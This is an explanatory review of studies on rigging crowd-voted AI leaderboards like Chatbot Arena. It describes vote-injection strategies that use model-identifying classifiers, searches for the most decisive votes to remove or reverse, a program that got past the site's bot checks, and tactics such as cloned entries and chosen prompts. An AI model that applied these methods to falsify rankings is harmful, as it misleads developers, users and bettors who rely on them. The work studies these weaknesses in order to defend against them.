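The detector can also raise false alarms by mistaking another model's answer for the target's. At a rate of 5%, the roughly 203,000 battles without Claude would have produced about 10,000 false alarms, three times the reported number of votes. The reported count seems to exclude them, since it is only 1.5% of the interactions, about how often Claude would appear. A real attacker would probably cast many more votes than the study reports but not need many more battles, because mistaken votes are spread over more than a hundred other models and their effects largely cancel. In a variant of the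 simulation where the attacker chose a random winner whenever the detector did not find the target, Claude's rise took 192,000 interactions instead of 206,000.

Adding models to an arena makes the target appear less often. Fleisig and colleagues count about 300 models on the live site, and if it drew evenly from all of them, the target would appear in one battle in 150. But if the total number of votes stays the same, each model also receives fewer honest votes, so the attacker needs fewer false ones. These two effects roughly cancel, so the number of interactions needed depends mainly on the total number of votes. The 206,000 interactions needed for Claude's climb equal 12% of the record. Fleisig and colleagues report that the text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so a similar climb there would take over 600,000 interactions if the gaps between scores were the same.

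In Cho and Kim's simulation on about 140,000 votes, OpenAI's o3 rose from fifth to first with 1,618 votes and 45,800 interactions, equal to about a third of the votes in the dataset. Voting against the leading rivals as well halved the number of interactions. These figures are only a rough guide, because the gaps between models vary a good deal.

Both simulations assume that every false vote counts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues present their figures as what an attack would take on an arena without bot checks or similar defences. Chatbot Arena already had such defences.

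### New models are cheaper to promote

Arenas don't draw all models equally often. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a program that got past the live Chatbot Arena's bot checks, requested 100 battles and voted "tie" in each to avoid favouring any model. Two models from the Yi-Lightning family each wrote 10% of the answers, although their public release was still two days away. With two answers per battle, each model must have appeared in about one battle in five. At that rate, 3,127 votes would take only about 16,000 interactions.

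A new model also starts with few honest votes, and its developer knows the release date in advance. Chatbot Arena's weighting of pairs hardly protects the new model's score, because it reduces the weight of honest and false votes equally when a pair is drawn often. Honest voters also see a new model unusually often, so their votes soon dilute the false ones, which protects the score more than the weighting does.

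## How much more does voting on every pair achieve?

With target-only voting on a leaderboard of 129 models, the attacker abstains from about 64 battles in 65. Omnipresent voting, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025 as "omnipresent rigging", uses those battles as well. The attacker identifies both models in every battle and casts whichever vote helps the target most, even if the target isn't one of the two. The strategy relies on the indirect effects in the influence formula, since a rival's lead over the target usually shrinks when the rival loses to any model.

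### How the attacker chooses each vote

In each battle the attacker can vote for either model, vote for a tie, or abstain. Min and colleagues described two ways to choose, one for attackers who have the past votes and one for those who have only the published scores.

An attacker with the past votes can test each possible vote by adding it to the record, refitting the Bradley–Terry scores, and checking the gap between the target and the model one place above it. They then cast the vote that most improves the target's position against that model. Once the target has overtaken it, they compare the target with the next model up. Min and colleagues also tried maximising the target's own score, but the target rose less, and less steadily. One likely reason is that some votes raise the scores of both the target and the model above it, which improves the target's score but not its rank.

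An attacker who has only the published scores can't refit them, so they estimate each vote's effect with the online Elo formula, which changes only the scores of the two models in the battle. For each possible vote, they calculate the target's expected win rate against each of the two models after the change, add the two rates, and choose the vote with the highest total.

Suppose the target has 1,100 points, and the battle is between C with 1,120 and D with 1,300. The target's predicted win rate is 47% against C and 24% against D. With K = 4, a vote for D moves about one point from C to D. The target's win rate rises by 0.15 percentage points against C and falls by 0.11 against D, so the total goes up. A vote for C would lower the total, so the attacker votes for D. In general, the attacker votes against whichever model is closer to the target in score, because a small change in score affects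 the win rate most when two models are evenly matched.

(The printed formula goes wrong when the target itself is in the battle. It compares the target's old score with its own new one, which favours a vote against the target. In the simulations, the target rose further when it appeared more often, so the code presumably treats those battles differently.)

Min and colleagues tried having the attacker update their copy of the scores after each false vote, using the Elo estimates, but the results were worse than with target-only voting. They attributed this to the instability of online Elo, and their attacker uses the original published scores throughout.

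### Results after 20,000 battles

Min and colleagues used a public record of about 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They built the starting leaderboard from 90% of the votes and kept the rest to simulate other users. In the main simulation, the attacker knows every model's name, nobody else votes, and the arena draws all models equally often. The six targets were small models such as Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, with an average rank of 92nd.

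The table shows how many places the targets gained on average. The target-only attacker abstains whenever the target is absent.

| Battles | Target-only | Omnipresent, with past votes | Omnipresent, with published scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 | 21 |

For 20,000 battles, the paper gives an average gain of four places across four versions of target-only voting, which differ in what the attacker does when the target is absent. Abstaining or imitating honest voters gained five places, voting at random gained three, and always voting "tie" gained two. The fairest comparison is therefore between the ten places gained by voting on every pair and the five gained by the best target-only versions.

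The advantage of omnipresent voting shrinks as the attack grows. To gain five places, the target-only attacker needed 20,000 battles and the omnipresent attacker 5,000, a quarter as many. To gain 13 places, the target-only attacker needed 50,000 battles, while the omnipresent attacker needed between 25,000 and 30,000.

These figures count battles, because Min and colleagues call every battle a vote even if the attacker abstains. The target appears in about 310 of 20,000 battles, so the target-only attacker casts about 310 false votes, while the omnipresent attacker casts up to 20,000. Omnipresent voting cuts the number of battles needed for a given rise by at least half, but it takes many times more false votes.

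### When the arena never draws the target

Min and colleagues also varied how often the arena drew the target. Even when it never did, omnipresent voting raised the target by five places with past votes and six with published scores. Target-only voting can't raise the target in this case.

About 310 votes for the target gain five places on their own, and nearly 20,000 votes on other models add another five or six, which roughly accounts for the ten places gained in the main simulation. A vote for the target therefore has about as much effect as 60 votes on other models. The other votes are still useful because the attacker has to request those battles anyway while waiting for the target to appear.

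Careless votes on other models can hurt the target. The target fell three places when the arena never selected it for a battle and the attacker voted "tie" every time. A tie raises the weaker model's rating and lowers the stronger one's. Most targets were in the bottom half of the table, so the models ranked near them tended to gain from ties, while the targets, which were in no battles, did not.

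### Misidentified models, honest voters and other targets

An omnipresent attacker has to recognise every model, which is harder than recognising one. To simulate mistakes, Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in some battles. With 10% of battles hidden, both versions of omnipresent voting gained eight places. With half hidden, the version using past votes gained four places and the version using published scores gained six. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker never updating the published scores, which means an earlier mistake can't mislead a later choice.

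Honest votes cast during the attack made little difference. With 100,000 of them, the attacker who had past votes still gained ten places, and the attacker who had published scores gained eight. This is a mild test because 100,000 votes add less than 7% to the 1.5 million on the starting leaderboard.

The choice of target mattered far more. In an appendix, Min and colleagues repeated the attack for 22 other models, most of them better known and higher ranked. Omnipresent voting raised these models by only two places on average, and target-only voting by about one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place and Llama 3.1 8B in 40th, whatever the strategy. An older version of GPT-4 rose from 12th to fifth when the attacker used published scores but did not move when the attacker used past votes. An attacker who always focuses on the model one place above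 may get stuck behind it, whereas votes against any close rival can lower several neighbours at once.

The ten-place gain comes from six small models in the lower part of the table. It doesn't show how far the same 20,000 battles would raise a leading model, whose developer has the most to gain commercially from a higher rank.

### Hundreds of votes or thousands?

Min and colleagues write in their abstract that omnipresent voting can improve a model's rank with "only hundreds of new votes". The smallest attack in their tables uses 5,000 votes and raises the targets by five places on average, or one place per 1,000 votes. A few hundred votes could well lift a model past a neighbour it trails by a fraction of a point, so the claim is plausible for a rise of a place or two. The ten-place rise, however, took 20,000 votes.

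This claim is also easy to confuse with the result of Huang, Nasr and colleagues, because the two papers count votes differently. They needed 322 votes to raise Claude one place, but casting those votes took 18,000 battles. Min and colleagues would count all 18,000 as votes. When Min and colleagues say "hundreds", they mean hundreds of battles in total, so their attack would need far fewer than 18,000.

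### A test with a real classifier

In the main simulation, the attacker already knew the models' names. To make the attack more realistic, Min and colleagues built a smaller leaderboard of 25 models from about 23,000 English votes and trained a classifier to recognise all 25. They collected answers to 4,000 prompts from each model, and training took a few hours on two graphics processors. On new prompts, the classifier identified the correct model 79% of the time. If its errors on the two answers in a battle are independent, it identifies both models correctly in about 62% of battles.

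The attacker promoted one of four models at a time. Using past votes raised the target by about five places on average, and Vicuna-7B rose from 21st to 12th. Using published scores raised the target by just under three places on average. Target-only voting raised it by just under two, even though Min and colleagues let that attacker recognise the target perfectly. Past votes therefore helped the attacker here, though they had made almost no difference on the large leaderboard.

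The attacker in this test reused the classifier's training prompts, which an arena could detect. Omnipresent voting still beat target-only voting when the attacker used new prompts, and when Min and colleagues added five models that the classifier had never seen. They also tested the classifier on 360 answers that three models gave through Chatbot Arena itself, and it identified the right model for 328 of them. But the live site has about 300 models, many of them closely related, and telling them apart is much harder than telling 25 apart. The paper doesn't state how many false votes the attacker cast on the small leaderboard, so readers can't calculate how many it took to gain each place.

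### Using the influence formula instead of refitting

Refitting the whole leaderboard to test each option takes a lot of computing. Oyarhoseini and colleagues replaced the refits with the influence formula and tested this on five sets of AI comparisons and two of sports results, from basketball and tennis.

In each test, the attacker tries to move a model across a boundary in the ranking, for example from 11th place into the top ten or from tenth place out of it. The attacker sees up to 120 pairs, one after another, and can either choose the result or discard the pair. The influence method needed about 74 actions on average, about a fifth fewer than the roughly 92 needed by the strategy of Min and colleagues.

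However, the comparison used only the version of that strategy that works from published scores, while the influence method had all the past votes. To promote a model by one place, the influence method and the version with past votes both aim to close the gap to the model directly above. The saving may therefore come mostly from having the past votes. The pseudocode for the published-scores strategy also repeats the error in the printed formula. If the code has the same error, the attacker using published scores voted against the target whenever the target appeared in a promotion test.

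The totals are small partly because the attacker has to move a model by only one place, and because most of the datasets are far smaller than the record that Min and colleagues used. The limit of 120 pairs also makes it impossible to tell how many votes the hardest cases would have needed.

### A rule that needs no calculation

Fleisig and colleagues tested their simple rule of voting for the target when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. By their account, the attacker needs to recognise only the target and can vote in all other battles for the answer they like less.

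They compared this rule with a greedy method that refits the scores for each possible vote and picks whichever winner helps the target more. Each method could add at most 10,000 false votes to a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models.

| | Greedy method | Simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest rise | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that could rise more than ten places | 23 | 21 |
| Models that could move into the top five | 8 | 15 |

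The simple rule did best near the top of the table, as the influence formula suggests. Lower down, calculating each vote separately gives better results.

Fleisig and colleagues present the greedy method as that of Min and colleagues, but the two methods seem to differ. In Fleisig and colleagues' description, the attacker chooses the vote that most improves the target's own score. Min and colleagues had tried that aim and rejected it in favour of the gap between the target and the next model. The simple rule might look less impressive against their original method.

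An attack with 10,000 false votes is large, equal to about a tenth of the dataset. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. How far a model could rise depended most on how many others were within 50 points above it, since a small gain in score moves it past several models when many are close.

Fleisig and colleagues repeated the attack on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. The same percentage of false votes produced about the same rise each time, so the number of false votes needed grows only in proportion to the number of honest votes. On a text leaderboard with 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000 false votes.

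### Voting against the leaders

Cho and Kim, who developed the InterPol detector, tested a compromise between target-only and omnipresent voting. Their attacker votes for the target when it appears, votes against any of the three leading models that appears without the target, and otherwise abstains. This takes four detectors instead of one for every model on the site. The list of leaders stays the same throughout the attack.

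The table shows the cost of promoting OpenAI's o3 from fifth place.

| New rank of o3 | Target-only: interactions (false votes) | With votes against leaders: interactions (false votes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4th | 1,000 (37) | 500 (53) |
| 3rd | 13,000 (442) | 1,300 (158) |
| 2nd | 16,800 (564) | 2,000 (243) |
| 1st | 45,800 (1,618) | 22,200 (3,066) |

The paper's headline figure, a 69.9% reduction in interactions, is the average across these four rows. For first place, the attacker needed fewer interactions but almost twice as many false votes. With four models to look out for instead of one, they could use one battle in seven instead of one in 28.

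To reach second and third place, the attacker also needed fewer false votes. A leading model's defeat is surprising, so it moves the scores further than another win for a strong target. Votes against the leaders also lower the scores of the models that o3 has to pass.

Going from second place to first took another 20,200 interactions, ten times as many as the climb from fifth to second, partly because the attacker's list was fixed. By the time o3 was second, it had passed two of the three models on the list, but the attacker kept voting against them. Dropping models from the list once the target had passed them would probably save votes, though perhaps not many battles, because the attacker would still have to wait for the target or the leader to appear.

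Two lower-ranked models show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 needed 59,600 interactions to go from 15th to first, and Llama 4 Scout needed 64,700 to go from 45th to first. Scout started 30 places lower but needed only 9% more interactions. For each model, moving from second to first took more than 20,000 of those interactions.

### Why the live cost is uncertain

All of these simulations assume that the operator counts every false vote and that the attacker can request as many battles as the attack needs, with no daily limit or filter on repeated prompts. The main results of Min and colleagues and of Fleisig and colleagues also assume that the attacker can identify the models as needed. Cho and Kim compared detectors of different quality, but their arena, like that of Min and colleagues, drew all models equally often.

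Min and colleagues also counted votes differently. They gave every vote the same weight, without the reweighting in the ranking code that LMArena later released.

A live test would settle much of this, but it would mean adding false votes to a ranking that other people rely on. Min and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in September 2024 and used only published votes to avoid contaminating the real record. Fleisig and colleagues also ruled out a live test on ethical grounds. Cho and Kim also worked entirely offline, and they advise using their interaction counts to compare strategies, not to estimate how many interactions an attack on a real site would need.

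## Why can so few votes change first place?

In the simulated attacks, promoting a model to first place took tens of thousands of battles, but Huang and colleagues changed first place on Chatbot Arena data by removing two of 57,477 votes. An outsider can only add votes, and only on pairs that the arena happens to draw. Huang and colleagues had the complete record and searched it for the votes that most affected the ranking. Their result measures how narrow the leader's margin was rather than how much effort an attack would take.

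Narrow margins are normal when two models are about equally good. If such a pair meets 10,000 times, one will typically win about 5,050 times by chance alone. Reversing about 50 results, or 0.5% of them, then swaps their ranks. With a million battles, the typical surplus above half is 500 wins, or 0.05%. Strategic votes can overcome these margins because they all favor the same outcome, while the quirks of honest voters largely cancel out.

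### Finding the decisive votes

Testing every possible pair of votes in the Chatbot Arena data would take about 1.65 billion refits. Huang and colleagues used the influence formula to narrow the search:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Compare the leader with each of the other models in turn, starting with the one closest behind.
3. For every vote in the record, estimate how much the gap between those two models would shrink if that vote disappeared.
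4. Sort the votes by this estimate and pick the most influential ones.
5. Remove them, refit the scores exactly, and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, go on to the next model.

The same procedure works for the top five or top ten by comparing each model inside the group with each model outside it. It takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

Because of the final refit, every change that Huang and colleagues report is real. The search can still miss some changes because it adds up the estimated effects of single votes, so it may overlook a group of votes that matter only in combination. Its counts are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed.

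### The two votes

The models that swapped places were two versions of GPT-4, from November 2023 and January 2024. Both removed votes were losses for the January version against much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (The paper contradicts itself about which version originally led. Removing a model's losses can only help it, so it must have been the November version.)

Upsets like these influence the fitted scores the most. One prompt was about how to package Python code, and the other was a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time.

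The votes could still be genuine, since a model that wins 90% of its battles loses one in ten. Removing only the unluckiest losses would inflate any model's score. The fit doesn't use the prompts, so any other loss to the same two opponents would have had the same influence.

The 0.003% figure also makes the change look smaller than it was, because most of the 57,477 votes involved neither version of GPT-4. Each of the 64 models in the data took part in about 1,800 battles on average, and two votes are about 0.1% of that.

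### Crowds, experts and AI judges

The table shows how many removals changed first place in each set of AI comparisons that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Data | Judges | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
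| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

First place was much harder to change in MT-Bench than in the other rankings. MT-Bench compares only six models on 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and better questions probably explain the difference. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because first place was also harder to change in MT-Bench than in every public arena when an AI did the judging. Wider gaps between the models may matter more. Basketball games have clear winners, yet removing 17 of 109,892 results was enough to change the top team.

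Using AI judges instead of human ones did not consistently make rankings easier or harder to change. On Chatbot Arena data, the human-judged ranking was slightly easier to change at first place and at three of the four other cut-offs tested. On MT-Bench, the AI-judged ranking was easier to change at every cut-off.

Deleting votes at random is far less likely to change first place. Huang and colleagues randomly deleted 1% of the votes in each dataset, repeating this 100 times. The leader never changed except in the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, where it kept first place in 77 of the 100 trials even though each trial deleted about 575 votes.

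### Removing, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared removals with reversals and additions, and allowed changes to up to 5% of the votes.

| Data | Removed | Reversed | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, public | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21–22 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | Not reached |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | Not reached |
| MT-Bench, experts | 92 | 46 | Not reached |

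Reversals were the most efficient, as the influence formula predicts. Three reversals changed first place among 57,477 human votes, and six changed it among 49,938 AI-judged votes.

The results for added votes are less reliable. An extra win for the runner-up over the leader has at least half the effect of the best reversal. Since 25 reversals were enough to change first place in Vision Arena, about 50 such wins should have been enough too, but the search found no solution with up to 1,492 additions. It appears to have allowed each possible result, such as "B beats A", only once, which leaves few useful results to add when a dataset has few models. The same restriction would explain why the search used nine additions in Chatbot Arena, where about six direct wins should have been enough.

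On Chatbot Arena, adding nine votes changed first place even when every added vote had to go to the higher-rated model. When the runner-up beats the model just below it, it gains almost half a win more than its rating predicts, and the result doesn't look suspicious.

Huang and colleagues changed first place by removing two of 57,477 votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later needed to remove five from the same votes, and they don't explain the difference. If both studies had fitted the scores identically, removing the original two votes would also have changed first place in the later study. So either the fits differ in some detail, or the later study didn't find the smaller set.

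Ties are unlikely to explain why the two papers' counts differ. The papers record ties differently, but both effectively count a tie as half a win for each side. The counts also differ for basketball, which has no ties (17 removals in the earlier paper and 24 in the later one). They match for three other datasets, including expert-judged MT-Bench. The largest difference is for WebDev Arena, with 18 removals in one paper and 179 in the other. One small set of removals is enough to show that a ranking is fragile, so the lower count is the better guide in each case.

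### Were the leaders tied anyway?

One could reasonably object that these models were never really first and second. If the data don't show which of two models is better, swapping their ranks changes little.

For the two versions of GPT-4, the objection is correct. Deleting 1% of the votes at random shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error). The leader lost first place in 23 of 100 such trials, so its lead must have been about 7% of a standard error. A second set of trials, which deleted 0.1% of the votes, gives about 6%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the honest votes had left the order of these two models almost completely uncertain.

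Ranking by confidence intervals does not remove the problem, however. Huang and colleagues also ranked models by the best rank their intervals allow, so that several can share first place. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes brought another model into the group sharing first place. On Search Arena, changing this group took 25 removals, fewer than the 61 needed to change first place when intervals were ignored. This method still has a sharp cutoff, because a model joins the group once its interval overlaps the leader's. Some model's interval will often end just short of the leader's, and then removing a few votes can make the two overlap.

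Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a much stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's entire interval had to end up above its neighbour's. On the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, passing this test took 12 reversals instead of one, or 19 removals instead of two. Across all the datasets, they report that it took about 13 times as many changes on average. That figure matches the median ratio for the 19 cases in which both tests were passed, while the mean is nearer 24.

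In another 13 cases, a plain swap was possible, but the decisive one could not be achieved within the 5% limit. Twelve of these involved additions, where the apparent ban on repeats would have made success harder.

For each dataset, Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested the neighbouring pair closest to meeting the strict test, whatever its rank. On Chatbot Arena, that pair was in 22nd and 23rd place. Doing the same for first place could take more changes.

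Still, 12 votes out of 57,477 is about 0.02%. Confidence intervals give little protection here because they describe random errors. In 10,000 battles between equal models, a score of 5,098 to 4,902 counts as statistically significant. Someone who could choose which results to reverse could turn an exact tie into that score by reversing only 98.

The ranking as a whole is much harder to disturb than any single place in it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 vote reversals to scramble the full Chatbot Arena order as much as possible, but by their measure of agreement, only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Deleting the most influential model and all its battles, about 6% of the data, disrupted the order more, changing the rank of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places.

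### A two-point lead in 2026

Leads within the margin of error are common on the live site. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's text ranking for 31 August to 6 September 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 ±5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 ±4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,504 ±11 | 2,906 |

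The influence formula gives a rough estimate of how many votes Opus 4.6 would need to draw level with Fable 5. The estimate assumes that every battle is evenly matched, the other models' scores stay fixed, and all votes have equal weight.

- Someone who could edit the record would have to reverse about 57 of Fable 5's wins over Opus 4.6.
- Someone who could choose the pair, but only add votes, would need about 114 extra wins for Opus 4.6 over Fable 5.
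- An outsider would need about 230 votes, cast for Opus 4.6 or against Fable 5 whenever either appeared. If the site drew evenly from 300 models, collecting those votes would take about 17,000 battles.

Fable 5.1 would have needed even fewer votes to tie for first place: about 25 extra wins against equal opponents. It was new and had only 2,906 votes, so each such win would have added about 0.12 points.

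Arena flags such cases by publishing a rank spread, the range of ranks a model could hold. In another table, the two leading models had 1,526 and 1,522 points, and each had a rank spread of first to third. By 22 November, the gap between the top two was 7 points, according to Arena (2026), but the leader's interval was ±10.

### Crowded parts of the ranking

A model's rank changes most easily where scores are close together. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* for 16–22 November, the models in seventh, eighth and ninth place all had 1,503 points, and the tenth had 1,501. A gain of just over 2 points would have lifted the tenth model three places, while the second-place model would have needed more than 7 points to reach first.

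The leader in the Chatbot Arena data was easy to displace mainly because the second-placed model was so close behind. With the full data, removing two battles was enough to change first place. When Huang and colleagues first deleted every battle involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals. When they deleted the battles of the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63.

Rankings don't become steadily more or less fragile further down the table. In the full data, removing one vote was enough to change the top ten or the top 20, while changing the top three took 29 removals. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found the top three hardest to change, and with one kind of addition it took about 120 votes.

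Crowding was also the best predictor of a model's rise in the simulations of Fleisig and colleagues. In their regression, the number of rivals just above a model had a coefficient more than four times that of any other feature. Models with many existing battles were somewhat harder to move. Together, the 11 features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. That figure is probably too high, because Fleisig and colleagues measured it on the same 55 models they used to fit the regression.

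### Does more data help?

The number of false votes needed to change first place grows only in proportion to the number of honest votes, as simulations by Fleisig and colleagues showed. This is because copying every vote in the record, honest and false alike, leaves the Bradley–Terry scores unchanged.

However, Fleisig and colleagues built their larger datasets by resampling existing votes, which keeps the gaps between models roughly the same. A real arena also gains new models as it grows, and those may cluster near the top.

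Proportional growth also requires a real difference between the models. If users truly prefer one model by 2 points, its expected surplus is about 29 wins after 10,000 direct battles and about 2,900 after a million. The surplus due to chance grows only from about 50 to about 500. Chance could easily hide the better model's lead after 10,000 battles, but after a million the lead would be clear, and reversing it would take thousands of votes. If users like the two models equally, only the chance surplus remains, and the share of votes needed to reverse their order shrinks as the data grows.

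## Has a public leaderboard been manipulated in practice?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of false votes changing the order of a public AI leaderboard. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said in a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The researchers had told them about the weakness in August 2024, which gave them about five months to look for signs that anyone had exploited it.

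This is weak evidence that nobody tried. A false vote looks the same as an honest one in the record, and a few hundred false votes may be enough to move a model by one place. The site's bot checks also had gaps, as Zhao and colleagues' voting program showed.

The operator may also have reasons to keep quiet about manipulation. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop*, points out that the arena depends on good relations with AI companies, which give it early access to their models. Accusing one of them of cheating would put those relations at risk. Companies also run their own models and send the answers to the arena, so a dishonest company could recognise its model's answers from its own records. Goedecke has no evidence that any company does this.

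One person claimed on Reddit to have rigged LMArena's leaderboard by using a script to vote while betting on the result. Commenters estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. LMArena replied that a Python script would not be enough to beat its defences, and the post was later taken down, reportedly at LMArena's request. One commenter pointed out that LMArena never said it had detected and blocked these votes. Outsiders can't tell whether the votes counted or the bettor was just lucky.

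### Who would profit from a higher rank?

AI companies have the most obvious motive to manipulate a leaderboard, because a high rank brings publicity, customers and investors. Arena's finances suggest that companies value its users' votes highly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, more than triple the December figure. The money comes from detailed evaluations that Arena sells to AI developers and other businesses, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

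Prediction markets give outsiders a motive too. People there trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and some contracts depend on which model or company leads Arena's text ranking. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of March* reproduces the rule for one such Polymarket contract, under which the winner was the company whose model had the highest score at noon Eastern time on 31 March 2026. About 3,400 traders took part in the contract on xAI alone.

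The betting-information site DeFi Rate reports monthly trading volumes for these markets in *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Polymarket's volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. Kalshi, a rival site, had under $100,000 in trades that October. An attacker could win only a small part of these sums, because volume counts every trade, including repeated sales of the same contract. For scale, Raab (2025) describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5 after noticing that other people had misread an online ranking.

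*Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by Castle, a company that sells bot detection, argues that manipulation can be profitable without guaranteeing a win. If someone holds contracts that will pay $50,000 if they win, raising the chance of winning from 20% to 70% is worth $25,000 on average. Manipulation is profitable if it costs less than that, including the risk of getting caught. It only has to last until the market checks the ranking.

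Castle's main example is a song that a burst of plays pushed to the top of Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026, while Kalshi was taking bets on whether the singer would have a number one that month. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial plays and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bets. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the plays. A correction could also come too late to affect the payout if Arena deleted false votes a few days after a market closed.

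Manipulation is most tempting when the race is close. On 24 November 2026, DeFi Rate listed three Google models at the top of the text leaderboard, with 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points. Every other company was at least 16 points behind first place, and Polymarket's prices implied a 97% chance that Google would win the month. The two-point gap between first and second place in early September would have been far easier to close, but both models came from Anthropic. Reversing them could have changed the result on Kalshi, where each contract names a model, but not on Polymarket, where each names a company.

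### Adding copies of another model

Someone can also move a ranking without false votes by entering extra copies of a model that the target does unusually well against. Fleisig and colleagues studied this tactic, called "strategic nomination".

Suppose every pair of models meets 100 times. B beats A in 55 of their battles, but A beats C 70 times and B beats C only 65 times. On an even schedule, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows total wins, so B leads by 120 to 115. Each copy of C then gives A five more wins than B:

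| Models on the board | A's wins | B's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 115 | 120 |
| One copy of C added | 185 | 185 |
| Two copies of C added | 255 | 250 |

With two copies of C, A takes the lead, although voters still prefer B to A and every vote is honest. This works only because the results don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If they did, B would also do better than A against C, and adding copies of C would leave B ahead.

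Fleisig and colleagues tested the method on the same votes they had used to test their voting strategies. For each target, they searched for the model whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies of that model. One target rose 15 places, from 19th to fourth, but most rose between one and seven.

These gains are probably too high. Fleisig and colleagues copied each model's battles along with the model, so any luck in the original results appeared 11 times. The dataset has about 70 battles per pair of models on average, few enough for chance to shift a win rate by six percentage points. A real copy would collect new votes, so the lucky results mostly wouldn't repeat. An attacker would also have to persuade the operator to list ten near-identical models.

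The same effect can occur without anyone intending it. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the data and checked whether the remaining models changed order. Some moved by up to four places. Removing Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Deleting the same number of battles at random produced some of these shifts but not all. For 38% of models, adding or removing a single other model gave a bigger boost than random deletions did in five trials.

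### Choosing favourable prompts

Voters can also help a model by choosing prompts that suit it. Someone who wants to promote a model that is unusually good at Hungarian can write every prompt in Hungarian and vote honestly. They don't need to know which model wrote which answer, so the arena's anonymity doesn't protect against this.

To simulate this, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each target ranked highest and added up to 10,000 battles in that language. The largest gain was again 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 extra battles changed some ranks.

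Luck is an even bigger problem here. The simulation added copies of existing battles, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. In 20 battles among 55 models, each model appears less than once on average. A target's "best" language could therefore be one in which it happened to win a battle or two, which the simulation then copied many times.

A second test is more convincing. Fleisig and colleagues divided the prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or maths, and the largest gain was still 14 places. These categories are presumably much larger than a rare language, so a few lucky results should matter less. Prompts in these categories would also look less suspicious to an operator than a sudden rush of prompts in Croatian.

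Adding copies and then choosing prompts raised one model by 45 places, but this was an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under this combined attack, while 23 did under the best voting strategy.

### Entering the same model twice

A simpler option for a company is to submit its own model more than once. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can benefit the company even if every voter is honest and the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly.

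The benefit comes from sampling error. Two identical entries collect different votes, so one usually ends up with a higher score, and the company can advertise that result. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. The table gives the average gain in points, assuming errors are independent and each entry gets as many votes as a single entry would.

| Entries of the same model | Each score uncertain by ±5 points | Each score uncertain by ±11 points |
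| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 8.6 |

The clone also becomes a new opponent for everyone else, which can raise or lower the original's score. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows. Their main result is that, with enough models and votes per pair, a company benefits from adding another copy if its model has a realistic but uncertain chance of finishing first on some leaderboard the company cares about. That leaderboard could cover only open models or only cheap ones, so the incentive isn't limited to the few companies competing for first place overall.

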